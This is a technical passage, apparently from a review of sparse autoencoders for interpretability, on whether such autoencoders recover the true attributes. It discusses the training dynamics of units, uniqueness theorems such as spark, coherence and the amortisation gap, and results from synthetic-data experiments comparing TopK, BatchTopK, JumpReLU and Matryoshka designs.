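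Till argues that combinations can also displace rare attributes. Suppose a layer has three units and a third attribute is perpendicular to the first two. With the L1 loss and λ = 0.2, a unit for the combination of the first two lowers the loss by about 0.107 on each joint input, while leaving out the third attribute raises the loss by 0.81 whenever that attribute occurs. Leaving it out therefore gives the lower loss when joint inputs are more than about 7.6 times as frequent as the third attribute. At λ = 0.05 the ratio is about 33, so a weaker penalty makes rare attributes harder to displace, but it also weakens the pressure towards alignment. A fourth unit could represent the third attribute, but it could instead represent the first two mixed in different proportions.

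Till proposes an extra penalty on dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In a commenter's quick trial on a one-layer language model, adding the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828 and raised the number of active units from 17 to 18. The trial did not establish whether the penalty removed combinations. The penalty would also work against an accurate solution if the true directions overlap, as they must under superposition.

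Spare units can stay inactive instead of representing combinations of attributes. Johnson and Corcoran trained a wide rectified autoencoder, with an L1 penalty, on a few clusters of two-dimensional points. Most units stayed inactive, and only three covered important regions of the data.

TopK changes the incentive because its loss contains no charge for activity. With two active units allowed, the aligned layer already reconstructs joint inputs perfectly, and a combination unit gains nothing. With only one allowed, a two-unit layer has to assign each joint input to one of its units, and the squared error is lowest if that unit leans towards the other attribute. The best angle φ satisfies

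tan 2φ = 2q/r

where q is the frequency of joint inputs and r the frequency of the unit's own attribute alone. For independent attributes at p = 0.05, the unit leans by 3 degrees. In the correlated example it leans by about 36. The lean vanishes as independent attributes become rarer, in agreement with a proof in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) that aligned units then minimise the error of a one-active-unit autoencoder to leading order. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) warns of the same mixing in practice. It argues that too low an L0 makes units combine correlated attributes, and that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0.

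### How training assigns units to attributes

Training won't necessarily find specialised units, even when they give a low loss. Till observed that few of Anders and colleagues' training settings came close to the lowest-loss solution for their data. Whether units specialise also depends on how they change from one input to the next.

Training starts from random weights. If all units began with the same weights, each would receive the same updates, and they would remain copies of each other. Random weights make some units respond slightly more than others to any given attribute. Each input then changes the dictionary vectors in a way that reduces the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, used the rule

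change in dᵢ = η(x − x̂)fᵢ(x)

averaged over a number of inputs, where η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. A unit with zero activation doesn't change. The same holds for the encoder weights of a rectified unit because, as Johnson and Corcoran point out, the reconstruction error for an input involves only the active units.

For example, two units might start with dictionary vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and encoder weights equal to those vectors, with only one unit allowed to be active per input. For the input (1, 0), the first unit's weighted sum is 0.8 and the second's is 0.6, so only the first becomes active. The reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48) and the error is (0.36, −0.48). With η = 0.5, the rule changes the first vector to (0.944, 0.408), or about (0.92, 0.40) after resetting its length to one. The first unit now responds more strongly to the first attribute and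 less to the second. If the next input is (0, 1), the second unit's weighted sum is 0.8 and the first's is 0.40, so the second becomes active and its vector changes to (0.40, 0.92). The small initial difference between the units has grown after one input of each kind, and further inputs will enlarge it.

Units also compete when several can be active. In Olshausen and Field's network, each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its activation and to the overlap between their dictionary vectors. They wrote in their 1997 paper that sparsifying an overcomplete code recruits only the dictionary vectors necessary for a given input. Units in an ordinary autoencoder do not inhibit each other while activations are computed, so the encoder has to learn to approximate this inhibition, for instance with negative weights like those in f₁ and f₂ above. The units still share one reconstruction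 error. If one unit already accounts for an attribute, a second unit can reduce the error only slightly, and under an L1 penalty its activation still adds to the loss. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as explicit competition, in which each activation must improve the reconstruction enough to warrant its size.

A unit's weight updates are more consistent when attributes are rare. A unit that favours attribute A is active mainly on inputs that contain A. If attributes are independent and p is 0.05, each other attribute appears in only one in twenty of those inputs, so A has by far the most regular influence on the unit's weights. At p = 0.6, each other attribute would appear in most of those inputs.

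Mathematical studies support parts of this account. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that if a single autoencoder unit starts suitably close to one attribute, only a small fraction of the training examples activate it. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) finds that, for neurons in ordinary networks, responding to several attributes is an unstable equilibrium, and that a neuron with a random starting point almost surely moves towards a specialised solution. Its analysis ignores interactions between neurons, a simplification its theory justifies early in training, when the network's weights are small. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) studies a different training method and finds that the random starting weights determine which neurons learn each attribute. These results suggest that specialisation can begin without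 an explicit sparsity penalty, and that a different random start may assign the attributes to different units.

### One active unit and one unit per example

The simplest case of competition is k-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. It assigns each input to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps. A sparse autoencoder does almost the same if only one unit may be active and its activation is always 1. The reconstruction is then simply the winner's dictionary vector, and Olshausen and Field's rule becomes

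change in dᵢ = η(x − dᵢ)

so the winning vector moves towards the input. If the activation may vary, each unit represents a direction instead of a point, and inputs that differ only in strength can share it.

Each k-means unit specialises in a kind of whole input. Ten attributes that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and k-means needs a centre for each to reconstruct them all exactly. Ten additive units can do the same if any number of them can be active together. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) develops a theory close to clustering, in which units compete for data as components of a mixture. It predicts that the units will resemble prototypes with global structure, and that competition will leave every unit dead unless the objective also keeps activations varied.

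Johnson and Corcoran relate rectified autoencoders to a softer version of k-means. This method calculates the average distance from an input to all the centres, gives each centre that is closer than average an activation equal to the difference, and sets the others to zero. About half the centres are active for a typical input, so several can contribute to its description.

With enough units, even clusters become unnecessary. Suppose a layer has one unit for each training example, and each dictionary vector points from the origin to its own example. One active unit then reconstructs each example perfectly. The L1 penalty equals the example's length, and no other exact reconstruction can have a lower penalty, because a straight line is the shortest route from the origin to the example. For an example with 20 perpendicular attributes of strength 1, the penalty is 20 with one unit per attribute,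 but only √20, or about 4.5, if the example has its own unit. The encoder can isolate the examples if they all have the same length and point in different directions. It gives each unit weights that point towards its own example and a constant low enough to keep it inactive on the others. Till notes that if lengths differ, nearby examples may also activate the unit.

A layer with one unit for each distinct input satisfies the training objective perfectly, but its units represent whole examples rather than attributes. It could also reconstruct a new input badly, because no unit represents that input's combination of attributes. Harpur describes a dataset of 4,096 patterns, each containing three shapes, with each shape in one of 16 positions. A layer with one unit for each shape in each position needs 48 units and activates three at a time. The sparsest layer has 4,096 units and activates one.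 Harpur therefore recommends enough units for the attributes but far fewer than the number of distinct inputs. The autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues were well within that limit. Even the widest, with 131,072 units, had about 61,000 training vectors per unit. That is too few units to give every vector its own, but many units could still represent common combinations of attributes.

### What the argument assumes

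The argument for one unit per attribute assumes that attributes are rare, nearly independent and combined by addition. Many properties of real data are not rare. Every photograph has an overall brightness, for example, and every word in a text has a position. Independence is also doubtful, since legal prose tends to be formal and scarlet objects are always red. The calculations above still hold with some dependence between attributes, but the limit is lower in a wide layer, where spare units make even occasional combinations worth representing.

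Treating the input as a sum of its attributes is an assumption. For language models, it is part of the superposition hypothesis. Images often violate it because objects hide one another. Where two white bars of brightness 1 cross, adding them gives a brightness of 2, but the brightness in the image is 1. Harpur built separate versions of his network for images of this kind. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add its dictionary vectors, so it could lower its error with a unit that subtracts brightness at the crossing, even though that unit would not represent any object in the image.

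## Mathematical results on when the true attributes can be recovered

Even if every input is a sum of a few attributes, each with its own fixed direction, a sparse autoencoder could fail to find them for three reasons. First, two different sets of attributes might add up to the same input, even when all the directions are known. Second, two different sets of directions might fit the whole dataset equally well. Third, even if only one set fits, the encoder may be too simple to identify which attributes an input contains. Mathematicians have mostly treated these problems separately. Many of the theorems on uniqueness come from signal processing and predate the use of autoencoders on language models. The theorems on autoencoders discussed here date from 2024 to 2026.

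### Known directions, unknown activations

A list of activations that reproduces an input exactly is a code for that input. When there are more dictionary vectors than dimensions, an input generally has infinitely many codes. More than one of them can be sparse, so sparsity may not identify the attributes that produced the input. For example, with the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 1) equals both (1, 0) plus (0, 1) and 0.25 times (1, 0) plus 1.25 times (0.6, 0.8). Both codes have two active units, so L0 can't distinguish them. If the attributes behind (1, 0) and (0, 1) produced the input, L1 is lower for the wrong code, at 1.5 against 2.

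*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the conditions that rule this out. One of them uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by suitable numbers that are not all zero. If an input has a code with fewer active units than half the spark, every other code for that input has more active units. This is because subtracting one code from a different code for the same input gives a combination of dictionary vectors that adds up to zero, which must involve at least as many vectors as the spark. The two codes therefore have at least that many active units between them, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

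The three vectors above have a spark of 3, so only codes with a single active unit are certain to be unique. A more useful example has five vectors in four dimensions: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (½, ½, ½, ½). Any four of them are linearly independent, so the spark is 5 and every code with one or two active units is unique.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary means checking an enormous number of subsets. Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two different dictionary vectors:

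μ = max over i ≠ j of |dᵢ · dⱼ| / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

An overlap of 0 means that two vectors are at right angles, and an overlap of 1 means that they lie on the same line. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a code with k active units is the sparsest possible if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Under this condition, however, minimising L1 finds the sparsest code, and so does a greedy search called orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, the search picks the dictionary vector that best matches what remains of the input, readjusts the activations of all the vectors chosen so far, and subtracts their combined contribution from the original input to get the new remainder.

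The condition above comes from a worst-case calculation for the first pick. Let all dictionary vectors have length one, and let k attributes be present, the strongest with strength 1. The other k − 1 attributes can each reduce the match between the input and the strongest attribute's vector by at most μ, so the match is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. A vector whose attribute is absent can match the input by at most kμ. The search can't pick a wrong vector as long as 1 − (k − 1)μ is larger than kμ, which rearranges to the condition.

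When many vectors share few dimensions, some of them must overlap. For m vectors in n dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

With 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, an expansion factor of 32, the Welch bound is √(3,100/319,900), or about 0.098. The condition then requires k to be below 5.58, so it covers at most 5 active attributes under any arrangement of the vectors. With 6, the match of a present attribute could fall to 0.51 while that of an absent one rose to 0.59. Autoencoders in use often have far more active units than the guarantee allows. Gao and colleagues' two-million-unit layers for GPT-2 small had 32 active units, but the Welch bound limits the guarantee for a dictionary of that size to 14.

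Donoho and Elad's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the five-vector example μ is 0.5, so the condition covers only one active unit, although the spark guarantees that codes with two are also unique. The difference is far greater for 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions. If every entry of the dictionary is an independent random number, the coherence is typically about 0.5, and the condition again covers only one active unit. Yet, as Bruckstein and colleagues note, the spark of a random dictionary is almost certainly the highest possible, here 101, so every code with up to 50 active units is unique. The coherence condition is so much weaker because it allows for every pair of vectors overlapping as badly as the worst pair.

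Uniqueness in the sense of the spark is of limited practical use, because two codes with 50 active units each can produce almost the same input. A small reconstruction error is then enough to confuse them. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, are more realistic. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the usual requirement for accurate recovery with suitable dictionaries, including most random ones:

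n ≥ C k ln(m/k)

The constant C does not depend on n, m or k. The permitted number of active attributes therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas under the coherence condition it grows only with the square root of that number.

### Whether the data determine the directions

An autoencoder has to learn the dictionary vectors as well as their activations. The data can't determine the order of the vectors, which is arbitrary, or their scale, since doubling a vector while halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Hillar and Sommer ask when the data determine everything else.

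The true attributes can be recovered easily if each input contains only one. Suppose every attribute appears at least once, and another dictionary of the same size also reproduces every input with one active unit. That dictionary must contain a vector along each attribute's direction. No vector can lie along two of these directions because they all differ, so the vectors match the attributes one to one.

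With two attributes per input, the individual directions no longer appear in the data, but they can still be inferred. Inputs that contain attributes A and B lie in one plane, inputs that contain A and C lie in another, and the two planes meet in a line along the direction of A. The general proof extends this idea to any number of attributes k. It requires that no two codes with at most k active units produce the same input, which holds if the spark is greater than 2k. It also requires data from every possible set of k attributes. If the strengths are random, k + 1 inputs from each set are enough. Under these conditions, every dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the inputs exactly, with at most k active units each, is the true one up to order and scale.

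This conclusion holds for any training method, including an autoencoder, as long as the reconstruction is perfect, but guaranteeing it can take a lot of data. For 3,200 attributes taken two at a time, there are 5,118,400 pairs, and about 15.4 million inputs are enough. With five at a time, the sufficient number rises to about 17 quadrillion, some two million times the 8 billion activity vectors that Bricken and colleagues recorded. Fewer may be enough in practice, because these numbers are again sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theory to noisy data and to cases where the spark condition fails or the learned dictionary is larger than the true one.

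The restriction to dictionaries of the same size matters for overcomplete autoencoders because nobody knows how many attributes a language model represents, and spare units can represent combinations of attributes without increasing the reconstruction error or the number of active units.

Reconstruction can't separate attributes that always occur together, even if the layer has the right size and the attributes' strengths vary independently. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both attributes are present in every input. The inputs spread over a quarter of the plane, and the data contain no second plane that would single out either direction. The vectors (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) reconstruct every input perfectly, with two active units and no negative activations, just as the true directions do. A penalty on activity may still favour one pair over the other.

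The same difficulty can arise even when no two attributes always occur together. Each of Harpur's 4,096 patterns contains three shapes, each in exactly one of 16 positions. Suppose any image v is added to all 16 dictionary vectors of one shape and subtracted from all 16 vectors of another. If the shapes always have the same brightness, v cancels in every pattern, so three active units still reconstruct each pattern perfectly, although 32 of the 48 dictionary vectors are now wrong. The data do not determine the dictionary because no pattern contains the same shape in two positions, or one shape without the others.

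### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

Sparse coding searches for each input's code separately, while an autoencoder computes every unit's weighted sum once and applies a cutoff. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the autoencoder as an amortised version of sparse coding, meaning that a single trained function replaces the separate searches. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes this function can produce and the best available codes. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that the gap can't be zero for an encoder made of one linear map followed by a cutoff. Their theorem covers cases where each input has up to K attributes, with K at least 2, and there are more attributes in total than dimensions. It applies even when compressed sensing guarantees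 that a search could recover the codes.

If 3,200 units receive an input of 100 numbers, their 3,200 weighted sums depend only on those 100 numbers. The possible lists of sums therefore fill a 100-dimensional slice of a 3,200-dimensional space, and applying a cutoff to this slice can't produce all the sparse codes that the data require.

Suppose that attributes vary in strength and that any two can occur together. A unit for attribute A should output the strength of A regardless of how strong another attribute B is, so B must contribute nothing to the unit's weighted sum. The unit's encoder weights must therefore be perpendicular to the direction of every other attribute. In the five-vector example, the weights of the unit for (½, ½, ½, ½) would have to be perpendicular to all four of the other vectors. Only weights of zero satisfy that, and with those the unit would never respond to its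 own attribute. With more attributes than dimensions, at least one attribute's direction is always a combination of the others, so a unit that ignores the others cannot respond to that attribute either. JumpReLU and TopK have the same problem because their active units also output a weighted sum.

A search does better because each choice can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the attribute of (1, 0, 0, 0) is present with strength 1 and that of (0, 1, 0, 0) with strength 0.5, so the input is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). If the encoder weights equal the dictionary vectors, the five weighted sums are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.75. TopK with k = 2 then activates the unit for (½, ½, ½, ½), whose attribute is absent, instead of the unit for (0, 1, 0, 0). Orthogonal matching pursuit also picks (1, 0, 0, 0) first, but then subtracts its contribution from the input. The remainder, (0, 0.5, 0, 0), has an inner product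 of 0.5 with (0, 1, 0, 0) and only 0.25 with (½, ½, ½, ½), so the second pick is also correct.

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues is about accuracy on all possible inputs with up to K attributes. They explain that it does not contradict other researchers' proofs that autoencoders with rectified units can converge to a correct solution for particular data distributions and starting points. The theorem also concerns activations, not dictionary vectors, so the decoder may have learned the right directions even if the encoder is inaccurate. A researcher can then keep the decoder and replace the encoder with a search. However, an inaccurate encoder can harm the decoder during training, because the decoder learns from the encoder's activations. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, sparse coding recovered both the activations and the dictionary better than an autoencoder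 did.

The type of cutoff also determines which attributes a unit can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes training as sparse coding restricted to the codes that the chosen encoder can produce. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit activates only for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so it can specialise in an attribute only if such a boundary separates inputs with the attribute from inputs without it. For instance, it could not specialise in medium values along some direction, because a flat boundary that excludes the low values includes the high ones.

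TopK units compete with each other, which gives them more flexible boundaries, but the same number must be active for every input. That suits attributes that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane and other attributes, such as whether a statement is true, as a single direction. They designed an encoder for attributes that differ in their number of dimensions and lack flat boundaries, and it identified some that the standard encoders had missed.

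### Recovery when attributes almost never coincide

The conflict inside a single unit arises only when attributes occur together. If every input contained just one attribute, the unit for A would only have to output zero when B is present, and a weighted sum of zero or less is enough for that. It would not also have to give the same output for A with and without B.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a sparse autoencoder can recover the true attributes under the following assumptions. The attributes are independent and equally frequent, and the angle between any two of their directions is at least 90 degrees. The encoder and decoder share their weights, the units have no added constants, and the training loss is the reconstruction error alone. As the frequency of the attributes approaches zero, the true directions minimise the loss, and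 the activations equal the true strengths. If there are exactly as many units as attributes, this is the only solution that minimises the loss, apart from reordering the units.

At ordinary frequencies, recovery generally fails, and Cui and colleagues give small examples of how. For instance, three attributes with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8 sum to (0.5, 0.2), and the units output 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction error is zero, but the total squared error in the strengths is 1.28. The second attribute, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, which was the weakest, and the third has an output of zero. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the two opposite attributes have already partly cancelled in the input.

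In another of their examples, the encoder introduces a further error. Three directions are 120 degrees apart, and their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same input. A search could find this second code, which reconstructs the input perfectly even though it differs from the true strengths. The autoencoder instead outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, which doesn't reconstruct the input perfectly.

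The conditions for full recovery are very restrictive. If 95% of the inputs with any of 3,200 independent attributes are to have only one, each attribute can occur in only about one in 32,000 inputs, and some 90% of inputs will have none. The condition on angles also limits superposition, because a space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n directions with no positive overlaps. A 100-dimensional space could therefore hold only 200 of the 3,200 attributes. Even the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues violates this condition, since its neighbouring directions overlap. The theorem supports the idea that rarity helps recovery, but it doesn't cover the very wide layers that researchers train on language models.

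Cui and colleagues propose a modified loss for less sparse data. It gives less weight to errors in input dimensions that mix more attributes. This narrows the difference between reconstructing the input and reconstructing the attributes, but it cannot fix the cancellation in the example with opposite directions.

### A training rule with a proof of recovery

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives a recovery guarantee that holds even when each input has several attributes and there are far more attributes than dimensions. It models each input as a sum of at most s attributes with non-negative strengths. The paper replaces the usual methods of enforcing sparsity with a rule that adjusts the constant in each unit's weighted sum during training. Lowering the constant makes a unit fire on fewer inputs, and raising it can prevent the unit from dying. This rule directly controls how often a unit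 fires, whereas Ng's penalty can be satisfied by activations that hover near its target value.

Under the data model and some further conditions, the paper proves that this rule recovers the directions of all the attributes. The proof relies on random starting weights, because in a wide enough layer each attribute is likely to have a unit that starts close enough to specialise in it. The extra units help by providing more starting points, even though fewer units could represent the same attributes. The result is compatible with the amortisation gap because it concerns the directions, which a decoder can learn even if the encoder's activations are inexact for some inputs.

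The proof applies to a simplified version of the rule. For language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the paper uses a more elaborate version, Group Bias Adaptation, and reports that it learns more consistent units than TopK. The proof doesn't establish that these units match attributes of the language model, since nobody has shown that the language model's activity follows the data model used in the proof.

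### Making autoencoders identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid assumptions about the true attributes by studying a weaker property than recovery. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data from the same source give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, apart from order and sign. This property is necessary for recovering the true attributes, because two runs that find different attributes can't both be right. It is not sufficient, because both runs could learn the same unit for "red triangle" and no unit for red.

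Two sparse autoencoders can have the same dictionary but different activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different units on some inputs. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) show how this can happen, because the input (1, 1) has two codes with two active units each.

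Their positive theorem therefore includes a condition on the dictionary. Take two independent inputs and pool the units that are active on either. For every list z of activations of the pooled units, the combination Dz of their dictionary vectors must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If δ is small, the pooled vectors are nearly perpendicular. The condition covers two inputs at once because the difference between two codes involves the active units of both, which is also why the spark must exceed twice the number of active units. Compressed sensing traditionally imposes such a condition on every possible set of units, which is impractical to check, but Nelson and colleagues need it only for sets that occur in the data.

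The theorem also requires low reconstruction error on almost all inputs, enough variation in the activations, and a wide variety of active sets, with no two units always active together. Two autoencoders that meet all these conditions have nearly the same dictionaries and activations, and the differences disappear as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a standard TopK autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. The first allows negative activations and keeps the k largest in absolute size, so that one unit can replace a pair with opposite dictionary vectors. Such a pair has an overlap of 1, which leaves no room for any active unit under Donoho and Elad's condition. They also add a penalty that pushes the dictionary vectors of units likely to be active together towards right angles. Finally, they let the encoder revise its activations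 over five steps:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(S z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

AbsTopK is the modified TopK function, and S is a learned matrix through which the activations from one step influence the next. An active unit can therefore suppress others that respond to the same part of the input, much as subtraction does in the greedy search. With all three changes, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly on artificial data. The multi-step encoder also reduced the reconstruction error on activity from a language model and an image model, but there it made the runs agree less. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mainly to difficulties in training, not to a limit on what the encoder can represent.

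### Which assumptions researchers can check

A proof that assumes data have a certain form can't establish that photographs or the activity of a language model have that form. Researchers can test some of the conditions on a trained autoencoder by measuring its reconstruction error, the coherence of its dictionary, and how nearly perpendicular the vectors are for units that fire together. But these measurements describe the learned dictionary, while the uniqueness theorems require properties of the true one. An autoencoder could learn well-separated vectors even if the directions of the true attributes overlap heavily.

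Reconstruction error is a particular problem because uniqueness theorems assume that it is zero or small. The error of Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder was large enough to make GPT-4's predictions considerably worse, and the part of the activity it failed to reconstruct could contain attributes that no unit represents. The theorems also require attributes to appear in many different combinations, but real attributes such as "scarlet" and "red" do not, because anything scarlet is also red.

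Some attributes may not have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers attributes that form curves or surfaces, as the days of the week do. A group of units could represent such an attribute with dictionary vectors whose combinations include the whole curve, or each unit could represent one point on it. In either case, no single dictionary vector equals the attribute, so one-to-one recovery is impossible even if the reconstruction is perfect.

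## Experiments on artificial data whose attributes are known

To measure how well an autoencoder recovers attributes, researchers make artificial data from attributes they define. They choose a direction for each attribute, usually at random. For each input, they pick a few attributes at random, give each one a strength, and add up the directions weighted by strength, so that the autoencoder receives only the sum.

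After training, the researchers compare the dictionary vectors with the true directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score of a true direction g is its similarity to the nearest dictionary vector:

recovery(g) = max over j of (g · dⱼ)/(‖g‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Some studies average this score over all attributes, and others count the attributes that score above a cutoff such as 0.8. This cutoff is lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, but a layer is very unlikely to reach it by chance. Among 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.34.

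In these artificial data, each attribute is a fixed direction and the directions add together, as in the superposition hypothesis about language models. If an autoencoder fails on them, the reason can't be that the attributes are curved or combine in a way other than addition. A success is less informative, because it carries over to real data only if real attributes also behave like fixed directions that add together.

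### Early successes

In 2022 Conjecture generated artificial data from 512 attributes, each represented by a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each input contained five attributes on average, and some attributes were much more frequent than others. An autoencoder with 512 rectified units and an L1 penalty recovered the directions almost completely. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought training might find directions that lowered the loss without matching the true ones.

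The result did not require precise settings. Recovery was good for penalty constants from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for layers with one to eight times as many units as attributes, although wider layers needed a larger penalty. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the attributes poorly. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduced the findings and mentions two further replications, one at Anthropic.

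Conjecture then applied the method to a language model with 31 million parameters. The results differed so much from those on artificial data that the researchers called for experiments to find out why. The artificial data may have been unrealistic in several ways. For instance, the attributes occurred independently of one another. Their directions were also random, whereas those in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues formed regular patterns such as pentagons.

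### Thirty-two attributes per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues considered two attributes per dimension too easy a test, because autoencoders for language models often have expansion factors of 32 or more. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made inputs with 20 attributes on average, each with a strength that varied around 1. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, each with 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, to match the total number of attributes and the average number per input. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its units in nested groups and adds up a separate loss for each group, so the first units must reconstruct the input without the rest.

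In one version of the data, every attribute occurred with a probability of 0.00625. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 attributes. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, even though all three explained about 67% of the variance.

A layer can explain 67% of the variance without finding the attributes because 3,200 vectors offer many ways to approximate a point in 100 dimensions. Even if the vectors are random, the nearest one to a given input accounts for roughly a ninth of its squared length. If each of 20 units explained just a tenth of the variance left by the units before it, together they would explain 88%. A one-step encoder can't choose units that well, but it can fall well short of 88% and still reach 67% with the wrong directions.

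TopK's success rules out some explanations for the other failures. It used the same data, width and type of encoder as BatchTopK, so the data must have contained enough information to find the directions, and a one-step encoder must have been accurate enough to learn them. The two methods differ in how they limit activity, and TopK's rigid limit may have made training easier. It did not describe the data better, since only about 9% of inputs contained exactly 20 attributes.

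Korznikov and colleagues do not expect this advantage to carry over to language models. When they froze parts of a TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B at random values, it remained competitive with a fully trained one on standard tests, as the other designs did. They conclude that TopK's good recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. However, the standard tests do not measure recovery, so they can't show whether TopK finds more of a language model's attributes than the other methods do.

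In the second version of the data, the attributes had very unequal frequencies, as the units of language-model autoencoders do. The most common occurred in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 per million. Each input still had an average of 20 attributes. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the attributes, and the other three recovered 7 to 9% each. Nearly all the recovered attributes were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered a few more of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

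Representing the rare attributes does little to reduce an autoencoder's loss. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of attributes account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK recovered roughly the most common 43%, missing attributes can explain very little of its remaining error, and most of it must come from inexact directions or wrong activations. Explained variance therefore could not distinguish a layer that had found the attributes responsible for almost all occurrences from layers that had found those responsible for about half.

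These experiments differ from Conjecture's in both the number of attributes per dimension and the number active at once. Conjecture's inputs had 5 active attributes in 256 dimensions, while these had 20 in 100, four times as many as the coherence guarantee could cover. Compressed sensing uses the quantity k ln(m/k), where k of m attributes are active. It is about 23 for Conjecture's data, far below the 256 dimensions, but about 101 for the newer data, which have only 100 dimensions. It would be about 355 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, if the model had two million attributes and 32 were active at a time. The poor recovery may be due as much to the number of active attributes per dimension as to the realistic width, and no experiment by Korznikov and colleagues separates the two effects.

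The attributes in both versions were independent. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the four methods on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset from other researchers whose attributes are correlated. In this table, similarity is the recovery score averaged over all attributes:

| Method | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
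| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In these experiments, the methods that reconstructed the data better mostly recovered the attributes better too, so explained variance helped somewhat to rank them. It was still a poor guide to the level of recovery. TopK with 20 active units and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their average similarities were 0.644 and 0.489.

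### The wrong number of active units

Researchers don't know how many attributes are active at a time in a language model, so they can't set L0 to the true number as Korznikov and colleagues did. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of setting L0 incorrectly. They made the rest of the task easy by using perpendicular directions and fewer attributes than dimensions in most of their experiments.

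Their smallest dataset had five attributes, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input had two on average. The first attribute tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder from the true directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the units for the other four attributes each acquired a component of the first attribute's direction. If the first attribute tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was negative. When the attributes were uncorrelated, the units stayed unmixed.

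Negative components could be especially troublesome in language models, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry whose dictionary vector has a negative Harry Potter component.

A larger dataset had 50 attributes in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 attributes active on average. BatchTopK recovered every attribute at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, many units were still correct, but others mixed several attributes. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed attributes. The researchers also built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to 5 active units. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed units. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would favour the trained autoencoder over the one built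 from the true directions.

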